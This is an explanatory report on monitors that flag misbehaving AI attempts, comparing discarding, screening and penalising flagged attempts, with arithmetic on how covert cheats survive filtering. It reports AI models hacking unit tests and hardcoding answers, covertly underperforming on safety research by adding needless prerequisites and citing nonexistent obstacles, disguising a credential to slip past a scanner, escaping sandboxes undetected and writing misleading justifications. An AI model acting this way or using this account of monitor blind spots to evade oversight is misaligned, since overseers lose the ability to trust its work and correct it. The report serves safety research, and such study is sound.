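# Discarding AI attempts flagged by a misbehaviour monitor: what survives, and when evasion is learned

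## Monitors, parallel attempts and what happens after a flag

An AI model can attempt the same task many times in parallel, and whoever runs it can keep some attempts and discard the rest. One way to choose is to have a monitor, a program that is often itself an AI model, score every attempt for signs of misbehaviour. This can happen when a finished model is in use or during training, when the monitor's scores may also shape the model. In both settings, any misbehaviour that gets through the filter is misbehaviour the monitor missed.

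Suppose a model has to write a function that takes a list of meetings, with start and end times, and returns the smallest number of rooms that will hold them all. Ten unit tests check the function, each comparing its answer for one list with the correct answer. The model makes eight attempts, and five fail. In the sixth, it solves the problem by sorting the times and counting the meetings that overlap at the busiest moment. In the seventh, it replaces the test routine with one that always reports success, and writes in its reasoning that this is quicker than solving the problem. In the eighth, it copies the ten expected answers into a table and adds a comment describing the table as a cache for speed. This function also passes all ten tests, but it returns wrong answers for other lists of meetings.

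The monitor flags the attempt with the rewritten tests, and the developer discards it. Two of the remaining seven attempts pass, the real solution and the fake cache, and they look identical on the test report.

The problem is invented, but both cheats are familiar. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on exercises from the programming site LeetCode. With no prompt or preparatory training to encourage it, the model learned to redefine the function that runs the tests. *TestJack* (2026), which covers the auditing of coding benchmarks, lists the less conspicuous kind of cheat, in which code contains constants that match the expected values or branches keyed to the exact test inputs. It suggests changing such an input slightly and running the code again, which would expose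 the fake cache at once. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also distinguishes tampering with the tests from fitting code to the visible ones.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the set-up. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), *ImpossibleBench* gives coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands) unit tests that contradict the written specification, so every pass is a cheat, and agents did pass. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), agents exploited a visible score in 403 of 1,326 runs (30%). That benchmark studies agents under pressure from users, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the behaviour is not confined to one model, since 12 of the 13 agents did it on at least one task.

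### What a monitor reads

An attempt is one complete try at a task, including the model's reasoning, actions and answer. Papers on training call it a rollout. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure that decides the reward without doing the intended task. The overwritten tests and the fake cache are both examples.

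*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. This works better than one might expect because models that exploit a flaw often write that they are doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". But the text may not match the computation behind it, and a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, acknowledges that such monitoring will miss harms that need no complex reasoning. The fake cache involves copying ten answers into a table, which takes hardly any reasoning, so this kind of monitor may miss it even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

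Other monitors read actions, which include the code, the commands and the final answer. Wong and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with no chain of thought, so their language-model judge saw only the output. An action monitor can see the suspicious table, but the comment can still mislead it. How much of the attempt the monitor reads at once also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes sequences in which each step looked acceptable but nobody would have approved the outcome. The company responded with a monitor that follows the whole sequence.

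A monitor can also read activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier trained to recognise misbehaviour from those numbers. The system in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reads activations from the network's last four layers while the model is still writing. A reassuring code comment has less direct influence on a probe than on a monitor that reads the text, but a probe can only detect patterns that resemble its training examples.

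Developers can combine different kinds of monitor. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up monitoring that runs activation classifiers on every token and passes anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which examine tool use, available reasoning and the full run of activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for this monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want developers to publish detection results for monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or everything, to show what the reasoning contributes.

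Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Wong and colleagues' probe gives a score from 0 to 1 and their judge gives one from 0 to 10. For the main experiments, they set both thresholds so that 5% of innocent validation examples would be flagged. A false alarm is a flag on an honest attempt, and a miss is a misbehaving attempt that goes unflagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when it is easy to draw another attempt from the model. False alarms can do more harm in training, where penalising one punishes the model for solving the problem properly.

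A survivor is any attempt left after the flagged ones are discarded, whether or not it cheats. The share of survivors that cheat depends on how often the model cheats and how often the monitor misses cheating. The next section calculates this share.

### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning lets a model act, scores the result, and adjusts the model's weights (the very many numbers that fix its behaviour) so that high-scoring conduct becomes more likely. Wong and colleagues used a common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which compares attempts at the same prompt with one another. In the simplified form that Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

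A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G) / G

where G is the number of attempts in the group. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. In the meeting-room example three of the eight attempts pass before any monitor steps in, the average is 0.375, and each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.625 against −0.375 for each failure. The update then makes every token of the passing attempts a little more probable in that context and every token of the failing ones a little less so. After many rounds of this, habits form.

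"Every token" includes the reasoning. Nobody graded the chain of thought in this example, but the reasoning that came before a rewarded answer still becomes more likely along with the answer. This is what Korbak and colleagues mean by indirect optimisation of reasoning. The formula has no term for honesty, so the real solution, the overwritten tests and the fake cache all earn +0.625.

### Four uses of a flag

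Once the monitor has flagged the attempt with the overwritten tests, the developer can discard it and leave the model's weights unchanged, discard it and train on the remaining attempts, penalise it in training, or stop and find out why it happened. Training on the remaining attempts and penalising the flagged one both change the weights. Investigating the cause doesn't, but a later repair may.

Discarding attempts without training the model is deployment filtering. The developer blocks the attempt, replaces it with something safer or sends it for closer review, and the next eight attempts come from the same model with the same odds of misbehaving. But if the filter blocks a single action and lets the attempt continue, the block becomes part of the model's context, and the model can react to it without any change to its weights. OpenAI's long-running model did this in the summer of 2026.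 When a scanner stopped it from using a credential, it disguised the credential and tried again. Discarding the whole attempt and starting again with no record of the block prevents this.

Leaving flagged attempts out of the training update is called screening. In the example, seven attempts remain, their average reward is 2/7, and the two that pass each have an advantage of about +0.71. With a penalty, the flagged attempt stays in the group and its reward drops. If it drops from 1 to 0, the group average falls to 0.25, the attempt that overwrote the tests gets an advantage of −0.25, and the two other passes each get +0.75. A penalty therefore discourages the overwriting, while screening only avoids rewarding it. Under either method, the unflagged fake cache is reinforced exactly as much as the real solution, and more than it would have been with no monitor. The worry about training on a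 monitor's verdicts is that it will strengthen undetected misbehaviour in this way. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum essay broadly in favour of the practice, grants that such training also optimises in part for misbehaviour that is better hidden. A later section covers Wong and colleagues' measurements of how large that part is in practice.

Stopping to investigate treats the flag as evidence of an underlying problem. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company had already followed a similar but slower process with its long-running model. It withdrew internal access, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, trained the model to retain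 its instructions over long sessions, added the monitor for whole sequences, and then restored limited access. The training targeted a suspected cause, forgotten instructions, instead of simply penalising whatever the monitor had flagged.

Even this route lets some of the monitor's judgement influence training. Korbak and colleagues warn that using a chain-of-thought monitor to find and patch holes in training environments might put "evolutionary pressure" on reasoning across successive training runs. The meeting-room example suggests how. The developer locks the test file, so the next model cannot overwrite the tests, but nobody noticed the fake cache, so using one still earns reward. This pressure is presumably much weaker than a penalty on every flagged attempt, since it acts only once per repair, but it pushes training in the same direction.

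### Missed by chance, by training or on purpose

Suppose a later audit finds the fake cache among the surviving attempts. It could have got past the monitor in three quite different ways, only one of which involves deliberate deception by the model.

The most ordinary possibility is a chance miss. The model cheated, as it sometimes does, and the monitor treated the comment about speed as a true explanation. Davies and Bearman note that rationalisation or biased reasoning in a chain of thought can mislead a monitor even without a deliberate attempt to do so. A fixed model and a fixed monitor will keep producing such misses at a steady rate.

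Learned evasion is a change in that rate. Wong and colleagues define monitor evasion as a model learning to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy, and they distinguish two routes. In the first, training exploits a weakness the monitor had from the start. If the monitor misses fake caches but flags overwritten tests, only the fake caches earn reward, and after enough updates they make up most of the cheating. The monitor judges any given attempt as well as before, but it now misses most of the cheating. In the second, training changes the model's internal activations, so that a probe gives the same cheat a lower score than it once did. Neither route requires the model to plan its evasion, because the updates favour whatever scored well, including unflagged cheating.

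Training can also produce misbehaviour that a monitor misses, even when no monitor is used in training. Yan and Hewitt rewarded three models for the wrong thing, such as exceeding a word limit that the prompt told them to respect, and trained control models on the right reward. The wrongly rewarded models hacked in 87% of cases on average, against 5% for the controls, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, while the answers could run to three times the permitted length. Since these models had no monitor to evade during training, a low detection rate after training is weak evidence on its own that a model adapted to the monitor.

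Concealment is intended only if the model takes account of the check and acts in order to defeat it. The disguised credential meets this standard, at least for the scanner. The case is clear because the model openly wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get round the scanner. If a model also kept that intent out of what it wrote, the evasion would look very much like a chance miss.

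Whether models can control their chain of thought on demand was an open question when Korbak and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Results since then are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to have a "substantially higher" ability to do this than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon no better at it than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for reasoning length. Davies and Bearman rightly add that a model able to reshape its reasoning won't necessarily choose to.

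Researchers can't tell which of these explanations is right from a single fake cache, because the code would look the same in each case. They can instead compare the monitor's miss rates before and after training, both in a run where its verdicts affect the updates and in an otherwise identical run where they don't. If the miss rate rises in both runs, the task reward is probably enough to explain the increase. If it rises only in the run where the verdicts affect the updates, the model has learned to evade that monitor. Miss rates don't show intent, so to judge that, researchers need a record of what the model was trying to do, which at present mostly means its chain of thought.

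## Discarding flagged attempts while the model stays the same

If neither the model nor the monitor changes, the effect of discarding flagged attempts is simple arithmetic. In a made-up example, a model makes 1,000 attempts at various tasks. In 800 it behaves honestly, whether or not it succeeds, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of these. In 180 it cheats openly, for example by saying in its reasoning that it will overwrite the tests, and the monitor flags 95%. In the other 20 it cheats covertly, meaning only that the attempt contains little evidence of the cheating, and the monitor flags 10%.

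| Kind of attempt | Made | Flagged | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Open cheating | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| Covert cheating | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 213 | 787 |

Discarding flagged attempts reduces misbehaviour from 20% of all attempts to 3.4% of those that remain (27 of 787). The filter also discards 40 honest attempts, which the developer can replace by running the model again. But the share of cheating that is covert rises from a tenth to two thirds.

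The filter removed two of the 20 covert attempts and created none, so the 18 that remain among those 27 don't show that the model has started hiding its cheating. A company that finds mostly well-hidden misbehaviour among the attempts that survive its filter has learned where its monitor is weak, but it has no evidence yet that the model is changing.

The general rule is easiest to write as a ratio of cheats to honest attempts:

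ratio after filtering = ratio before filtering × m / (1 − f)

Here m is the share of cheats the monitor misses and f is the share of honest attempts it flags. In the example, m is 27/200, or 13.5%, and f is 5%, so the ratio drops from one cheat for every 4 honest attempts to one for every 28.

The share of cheating among the surviving attempts therefore depends as much on the model as on the monitor. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the monitor in the example missed 13.5% of each model's cheating, cheating attempts would make up about 0.1% of the first model's survivors and 19% of the second's.

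Catching more open cheats doesn't help much beyond a certain point. A monitor that caught all 180 would still leave the 18 covert ones, or 2.3% of the survivors. A second monitor helps only if it misses different cheats from the first. In tests of payment approval, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that misleading evidence planted in one source fooled only the monitors that read that source.

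Covert cheating in this sense is fairly common in real models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the tests covered five models with 475 runs each, and some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the cheating step. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models identified their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone.

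In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when doing safety research. Most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, so discarding flagged sessions would have removed hardly any of it. The researchers also gave the model coding tasks that were described as either safety research or capabilities research but were otherwise matched. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model found the tasks dubious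 but didn't want to refuse openly.

### Retrying until an attempt passes

In the first example, honest failures counted as survivors. Often a developer has no use for failures and keeps sampling until something works. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the task is very hard and that the developer accepts an attempt if it passes the tests and the monitor doesn't flag it. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of solving the task honestly, a 10% chance of cheating openly and a 0.5% chance of cheating covertly. Every cheat passes the tests, and the rest of the attempts fail. With the same monitor as before, the chances of acceptance on each attempt are:

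- honest solution: 0.1% × 0.95 = 0.095%
- open cheat: 10% × 0.05 = 0.5%
- covert cheat: 0.5% × 0.90 = 0.45%

These add up to 1.045%, of which cheats account for 0.95 points. About 91% of accepted attempts are cheats.

The monitor reduces the ratio of cheats to honest solutions among the passing attempts from 105 to 1 to 10 to 1. That is still far worse than in the earlier example, where the monitor left only 3.4% misbehaviour, because honest success is now so rare that even the small fraction of cheats the monitor misses greatly outnumbers it. Slightly more than half of the accepted cheats are open ones, which the monitor nearly always catches, because the model makes so many of them.

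To bring cheats down to half of the accepted attempts, a monitor would have to catch about 99% of all cheating. Even if it caught every open cheat, it would still have to catch about 81% of the covert ones, up from 10%.

Running more attempts doesn't lower the share of cheats among accepted attempts either. It only makes it more likely that the developer ends up with something to accept. The chance of accepting at least one attempt out of 100 is 1 − (1 − 0.01045)^100, or about 65%. With 500 attempts it is over 99%. In both cases, an accepted attempt on this task has a 91% chance of being a cheat.

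The discarded attempts give a useful warning, though. In this example, the monitor flags about 90% of the attempts that pass the tests. A developer who looks only at the accepted answer won't see that nearly every other passing attempt was suspicious, which should make them very reluctant to trust this one. This is a good reason to keep the flagged attempts on file, and to stop and investigate when they pile up instead of sampling until one is accepted.

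In the extreme case, the task has no honest solution, as with the contradictory tests of ImpossibleBench, so any accepted attempt is a cheat the monitor missed. A task can also be impossible by accident. Help Net Security describes an AISI test that was unsolvable because someone had set it up wrongly. One model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but a less conspicuous cheat might not have.

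### How much do monitors miss?

The 10% catch rate for covert cheating was made up, and the real rate is hard to measure because unnoticed misses aren't counted. Researchers can study it indirectly by testing whether models have the abilities needed to mislead a monitor, or by provoking misbehaviour in a simulation and counting how often the monitor misses it.

*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach. Its test, CoT-Control, contains 14,076 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as a genetics question with an instruction not to write the word "chromosome" while reasoning. The idea is that a model that can't keep a single word out of its reasoning will probably struggle to keep a plan out of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the instruction 2.7% of the time when it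 applied to the reasoning and 61.9% when it applied to the final answer. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores by at most 4 percentage points.

The 13 models' scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI reports in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that no model it counted as current scored above 15.4%. In one failure, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already written it, and then wrote it four more times.

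In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored so high because its training had put pressure on its chain of thought. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the worry that training on reasoning teaches models to manage how their reasoning looks. Another participant objected that the test measures obedience to odd instructions rather than the ability to do something forbidden unnoticed. That participant gave success rates of 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, where models try to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. The reply was that current models have little motive to pursue harmful side tasks, so a failure there may not reflect a lack of ability. That seems fair, but it also means that a low CoT-Control score is reassuring about only one route to evasion.

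The scores are no longer low. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, on reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when the testers told it they were monitoring its chain of thought. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

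In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied what affects two abilities of models, controlling their written reasoning and solving problems without writing any. They found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does pretraining that makes a model better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the written reasoning. They expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

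The finding about reinforcement learning contradicts an earlier one by Chen and colleagues. In their study, an open model's control over its reasoning fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics, and they saw a similar decline after reasoning training in four model families. The OpenAI study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business site Инк, so it is probably the better guide to future models. Инк also reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. Such control may be necessary for some kinds of evasion, but it evidently isn't sufficient.

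In AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take a similarly gloomy view. They write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

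AISI also tested evasion more directly by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what a model can reach) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI refers to only as DERWENT reached 32%.

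The 45% leaves out refusals, which were 64% of the runs, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. But the monitor missed at least 45% of the attempts the model carried out, because the figure doesn't count failed escapes that raised no alarm as misses. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so the attempts that get through are likely to be simple, like the fake cache in the meeting-room example.

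Showing a monitor the reasoning as well as the actions can make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. By the formula above, if the false alarm rate stayed the same, the ratio of cheats to honest attempts among the survivors would be about 2.7 times as high. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse, and Exame adds that in other research the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they had missed in the actions. AISI notes a possible weakness in using a monitor from the same family as the model it checks, since the two may have the same blind spots.

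A persuasive excuse would explain a result like this, and models have written such excuses. AISI ran follow-up tests on an incident in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on a real software project. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model would either agree that an attack would do harm and then go ahead, or wrongly conclude that its targets were simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real. A monitor that believed the model's explanations would therefore mistake some real attacks for simulated ones.

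These numbers all come from tests in which researchers asked for the concealment or set up the temptation. 凤凰网 points out that the AISI report has no data on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. So the tests don't provide a value of m for real deployments, though they make it unwise to assume m is small.

### Choosing between whole models

In 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott made a similar calculation about whole models instead of single attempts. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one with the goals they intended, but most of the ideas are bad. A model trained with a random idea has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. They train a model and test it, and if it fails, they discard it and train another with a new idea.

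Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the chance for a model picked at random. But misaligned models that the test fails to detect make up 50% of the accepted models, up from 9% of the candidates. As with the 1,000 attempts, selection increases their share without creating any.

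MacDermott contrasts this with penalising a model during training whenever it fails the test. He assumes that for any misaligned model that fails, a very small change to the weights would produce a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably make that change, so the finished model would pass the test but its chance of being aligned would still be about 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that the 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, whereas the 10% is an intuition about where training would lead.

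He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. One stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize on it, and the first person to walk past gets ChatGPT to translate it. Translating the sentence is a decent test of French only if people don't see it in advance.

The 50% figure could be wrong in several ways. MacDermott himself accepts that it depends on fairly generous numbers. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the accepted model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

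A more interesting objection is that candidates aren't independent. The same people, with the same beliefs about how AI works, come up with all the ideas on the list, so perhaps most of the ideas work or almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the developers keep going for long enough, some model will pass the test in either case, so retrying until one passes gives a 10% chance of an aligned model, which is no better than training on the test. But the chance that a passing model is aligned depends on how many models failed before it. If the first model passes, the chance is 50%, as before. It falls to 10% if one model failed first, and to just over 1% if two did. Each failure is evidence about the whole list, which developers ignore if they just move on to the next idea.

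The same thing can happen with attempts at a task. They all face the same tests and come from the same model, so a run of flagged passes suggests that the model can pass that task only by cheating.

Another objection is that developers don't search at random. They try ideas similar to the ones that scored well, so the test influences what they build next even though it never enters the training. MacDermott concedes this, but argues that the influence is much weaker than that of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step towards a better score. He points out that ordinary machine learning uses held-out validation scores in this way, and that although developers sometimes overfit to them, they do so far less than to the training data. I think this argument is roughly right for a handful of retries, but it gets weaker each time somebody studies the scores before choosing what to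 try next.

A published response went further and denied that it is always better to keep the test out of training. It accepts that training on an imperfect sign of alignment makes the test less informative, but argues that this training may also make more of the models aligned, and that either effect could be larger. If training on the test made every model pass, the test would no longer separate good models from bad. By MacDermott's numbers, training would then have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to match the result of resampling.

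According to the response, that is most plausible early in training, when a model's values are still forming and it is not yet able to fake the test. With MacDermott's numbers, only 18% of models pass, so developers would have to train five or six on average to get one they accept, at a cost of $10 billion each in the response's hypothetical example. The response recommends using a good test on cheap trial runs to find and drop bad training ideas, rather than discarding finished models one after another.

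So the case for discarding over training is less general than MacDermott's example suggests. It is strongest for the filter at the start of this section, which discards attempts by a fixed model. That has three advantages that discarding whole models lacks: each attempt takes little compute, the developer can generate as many as they like, and nothing in the procedure makes the next attempt better at passing the monitor.

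### When survivors are used again

A filter does more than select among attempts when the survivors affect later attempts. The most obvious way this happens is through training, either by screening attempts during reinforcement learning or by training the next model to imitate the accepted ones. But a developer can also change what the model does without changing its weights, by pasting successful attempts into the prompt as examples, letting attempts leave notes in a shared file, or starting new attempts from the half-finished work of old ones. If a fake cache survives along with a note that the tests compare only ten values, the next attempts no longer have the same odds of cheating as the first. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages, so attempts can pass on information even when the developer never intended it.

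How much harm this does depends on which survivors the developer reuses. Suppose a new model imitates the survivors perfectly, cheating exactly as often as they did. With the 787 survivors of the first example, the result is fairly good, because most of them were honest. Open cheating falls from 18% of attempts to about 1%, while covert cheating rises only slightly, from 2.0% to 2.3%.

After training on the accepted attempts from the hard task, the new model cheats covertly on 43% of its attempts at such tasks, up from 0.5% for the old model, and cheats openly on another 48%. It also solves the task honestly 9% of the time, up from 0.1%, so anyone who measured only the pass rate would think the training had worked well. No real training procedure copies its data this exactly, and most training sets mix easy tasks with hard ones. But the monitor was the same in both cases, and so was its rate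 of misses for each kind of cheating. The difference came from keeping only the attempts that passed, on a task where passing nearly always meant cheating.

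## A coding experiment that compared penalising with screening

So far, this report has assumed that the monitor misses a fixed share of each kind of cheating, but that share can change once the monitor's flags affect training and the model changes. Wong, Engels and Nanda measured this with Qwen3-4B, first in *Steering RL Training* (2025) and then on a larger scale in their 2026 paper. They kept the model and the kind of problem the same and varied the monitor and what happened to flagged attempts, so penalties and screening can be compared fairly directly.

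### The loophole

The model trained on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, and about 20% of its attempts succeeded at the start. At each of 200 steps, it made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. A program that passed all the tests earned 3 points, and code in the right format earned another half point whether or not it worked. The researchers ran each set-up three times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the problems, among other things.

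The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. It didn't mention that if the model defined a function with that name in its answer, the model's version would replace the real one. *Steering RL Training* argues that researchers could easily create such a loophole by accident if they load the tests before running the model's code.

An attempt counted as a hack if it passed the model's own version of run_tests() but failed the real tests. If the model overwrote the function but also solved the problem, the attempt counted as correct, and the researchers recorded the attempted hack separately.

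Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without a monitor, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79% of its answers to test problems were hacks, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the function. Some of its versions returned without testing anything, while others only printed results or contained tests that matched the model's own wrong answer. The researchers gave the function other names, such as verify_answer, in this final evaluation, so the model had learned something more general than writing a function called run_tests().

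Some of this may have been confusion about what the function was for. When the prompt explained that run_tests() checks the answers and raises an error if one is wrong, the model still learned to hack, but only in about 21% of cases. That figure comes from a single run, and single runs of this experiment are unreliable.

Other small models behave similarly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B rewrite the same kind of test function. Both models tried to do so from the first few steps but mostly failed, because they wrote real tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. They then went back to solving problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they replaced the tests with print statements, and successful hacking took over. The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models.

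### What each update rewards

The usual version of GRPO, which Wu and Tang state, also divides the advantage from the first section by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem. It solves the problem honestly in one, cheats in two, and fails honestly in the last. The monitor catches one of the cheats and misses the other. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and a penalty takes away the whole reward of a flagged attempt. The advantages are then:

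| Attempt | No monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.58 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Caught cheat | +0.58 | −1 | none |
| Missed cheat | +0.58 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Honest failure | −1.73 | −1 | −1.41 |

Without a monitor, three of the four attempts earn 1, so the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The penalty gives the caught cheat 0 instead of 1, which makes the average and the standard deviation both 0.5. Screening leaves three attempts, with an average of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

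As in the meeting-room example, the missed cheat earns as much as the honest success, and only the penalty pushes the caught cheat down.

The two cheats differ only in whether the monitor noticed them, and the gap between them is 2 with a penalty and about 0.7 with screening. A penalty therefore discourages cheating more strongly, but it also trains the model more strongly to avoid the monitor.

With a penalty of this size, being caught cheating is no worse for the model than failing honestly. On a problem it can't solve, the model therefore loses nothing by cheating, and it gains the full reward if the monitor misses the cheat.

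### Penalties stopped more of the hacking

The researchers could identify every hack by running the real tests, so they began with a monitor that made no mistakes. The hacking rate after training was about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% with screening. In both cases the model also became slightly better at coding than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

The researchers then flipped some of the labels at random, reducing their accuracy to 90% or 70%. Penalties still suppressed more hacking than screening did, but they did more damage to the model's coding, probably because each false alarm penalised a good solution. Even so, hacking averaged 15% with a penalty and 90% accurate labels, because it took over in one of the three runs.

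An activation probe did better, although it was less accurate. The researchers had trained it on hacks from this loophole and two similar ones. It was right about 80% of the time during training with a penalty, but the hacking rate after training was 0%, and no run contained more than three hacks in its 51,200 attempts. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may pick up early signs of hacking. But with so few hacks, nearly all of its mistakes must have been false alarms, so its 80% accuracy is weak evidence of how much hacking it would let through. The randomly flipped labels missed a tenth of the hacks by design.

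When the researchers used the same probe for screening, hacking took over in one run of three.

The last monitor was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It caught about 85–95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%. Penalising the attempts it flagged still gave some protection against hacking. When flagged attempts were screened out instead, hacking took over in two of three runs. With either method, the model being trained learned noticeably less coding than it did with the probe or with perfect labels.

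Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening preserved slightly more coding ability, by about 2.3 percentage points at the same monitor accuracy. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or 40–60%, so an average over three seeds mostly reflects how many of them ended in the higher range. It is reasonably clear from the whole set of runs that penalties led to less hacking than screening, but the ranking of any two monitors is not clear.

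### How hacking returned under perfect screening

Screening with perfect labels still allowed some hacking, which is surprising because it removed every hack before the update. The researchers attribute this to related behaviour that screening left in place. An attempt that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem was not a hack by their definition, so it stayed in training and earned the full reward. Overwriting became more common, and a model that habitually overwrites the tests will hack whenever its solution is wrong.

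A small calculation suggests that screening can encourage a model to overwrite tests. Suppose the model makes 20 attempts, overwrites the tests in ten of them, and solves the problem in two of every ten attempts whether or not it overwrites the tests. The ten ordinary attempts then include two successes and eight failures. The ten that overwrite the tests include two correct solutions and eight hacks, and a perfect monitor removes the hacks.

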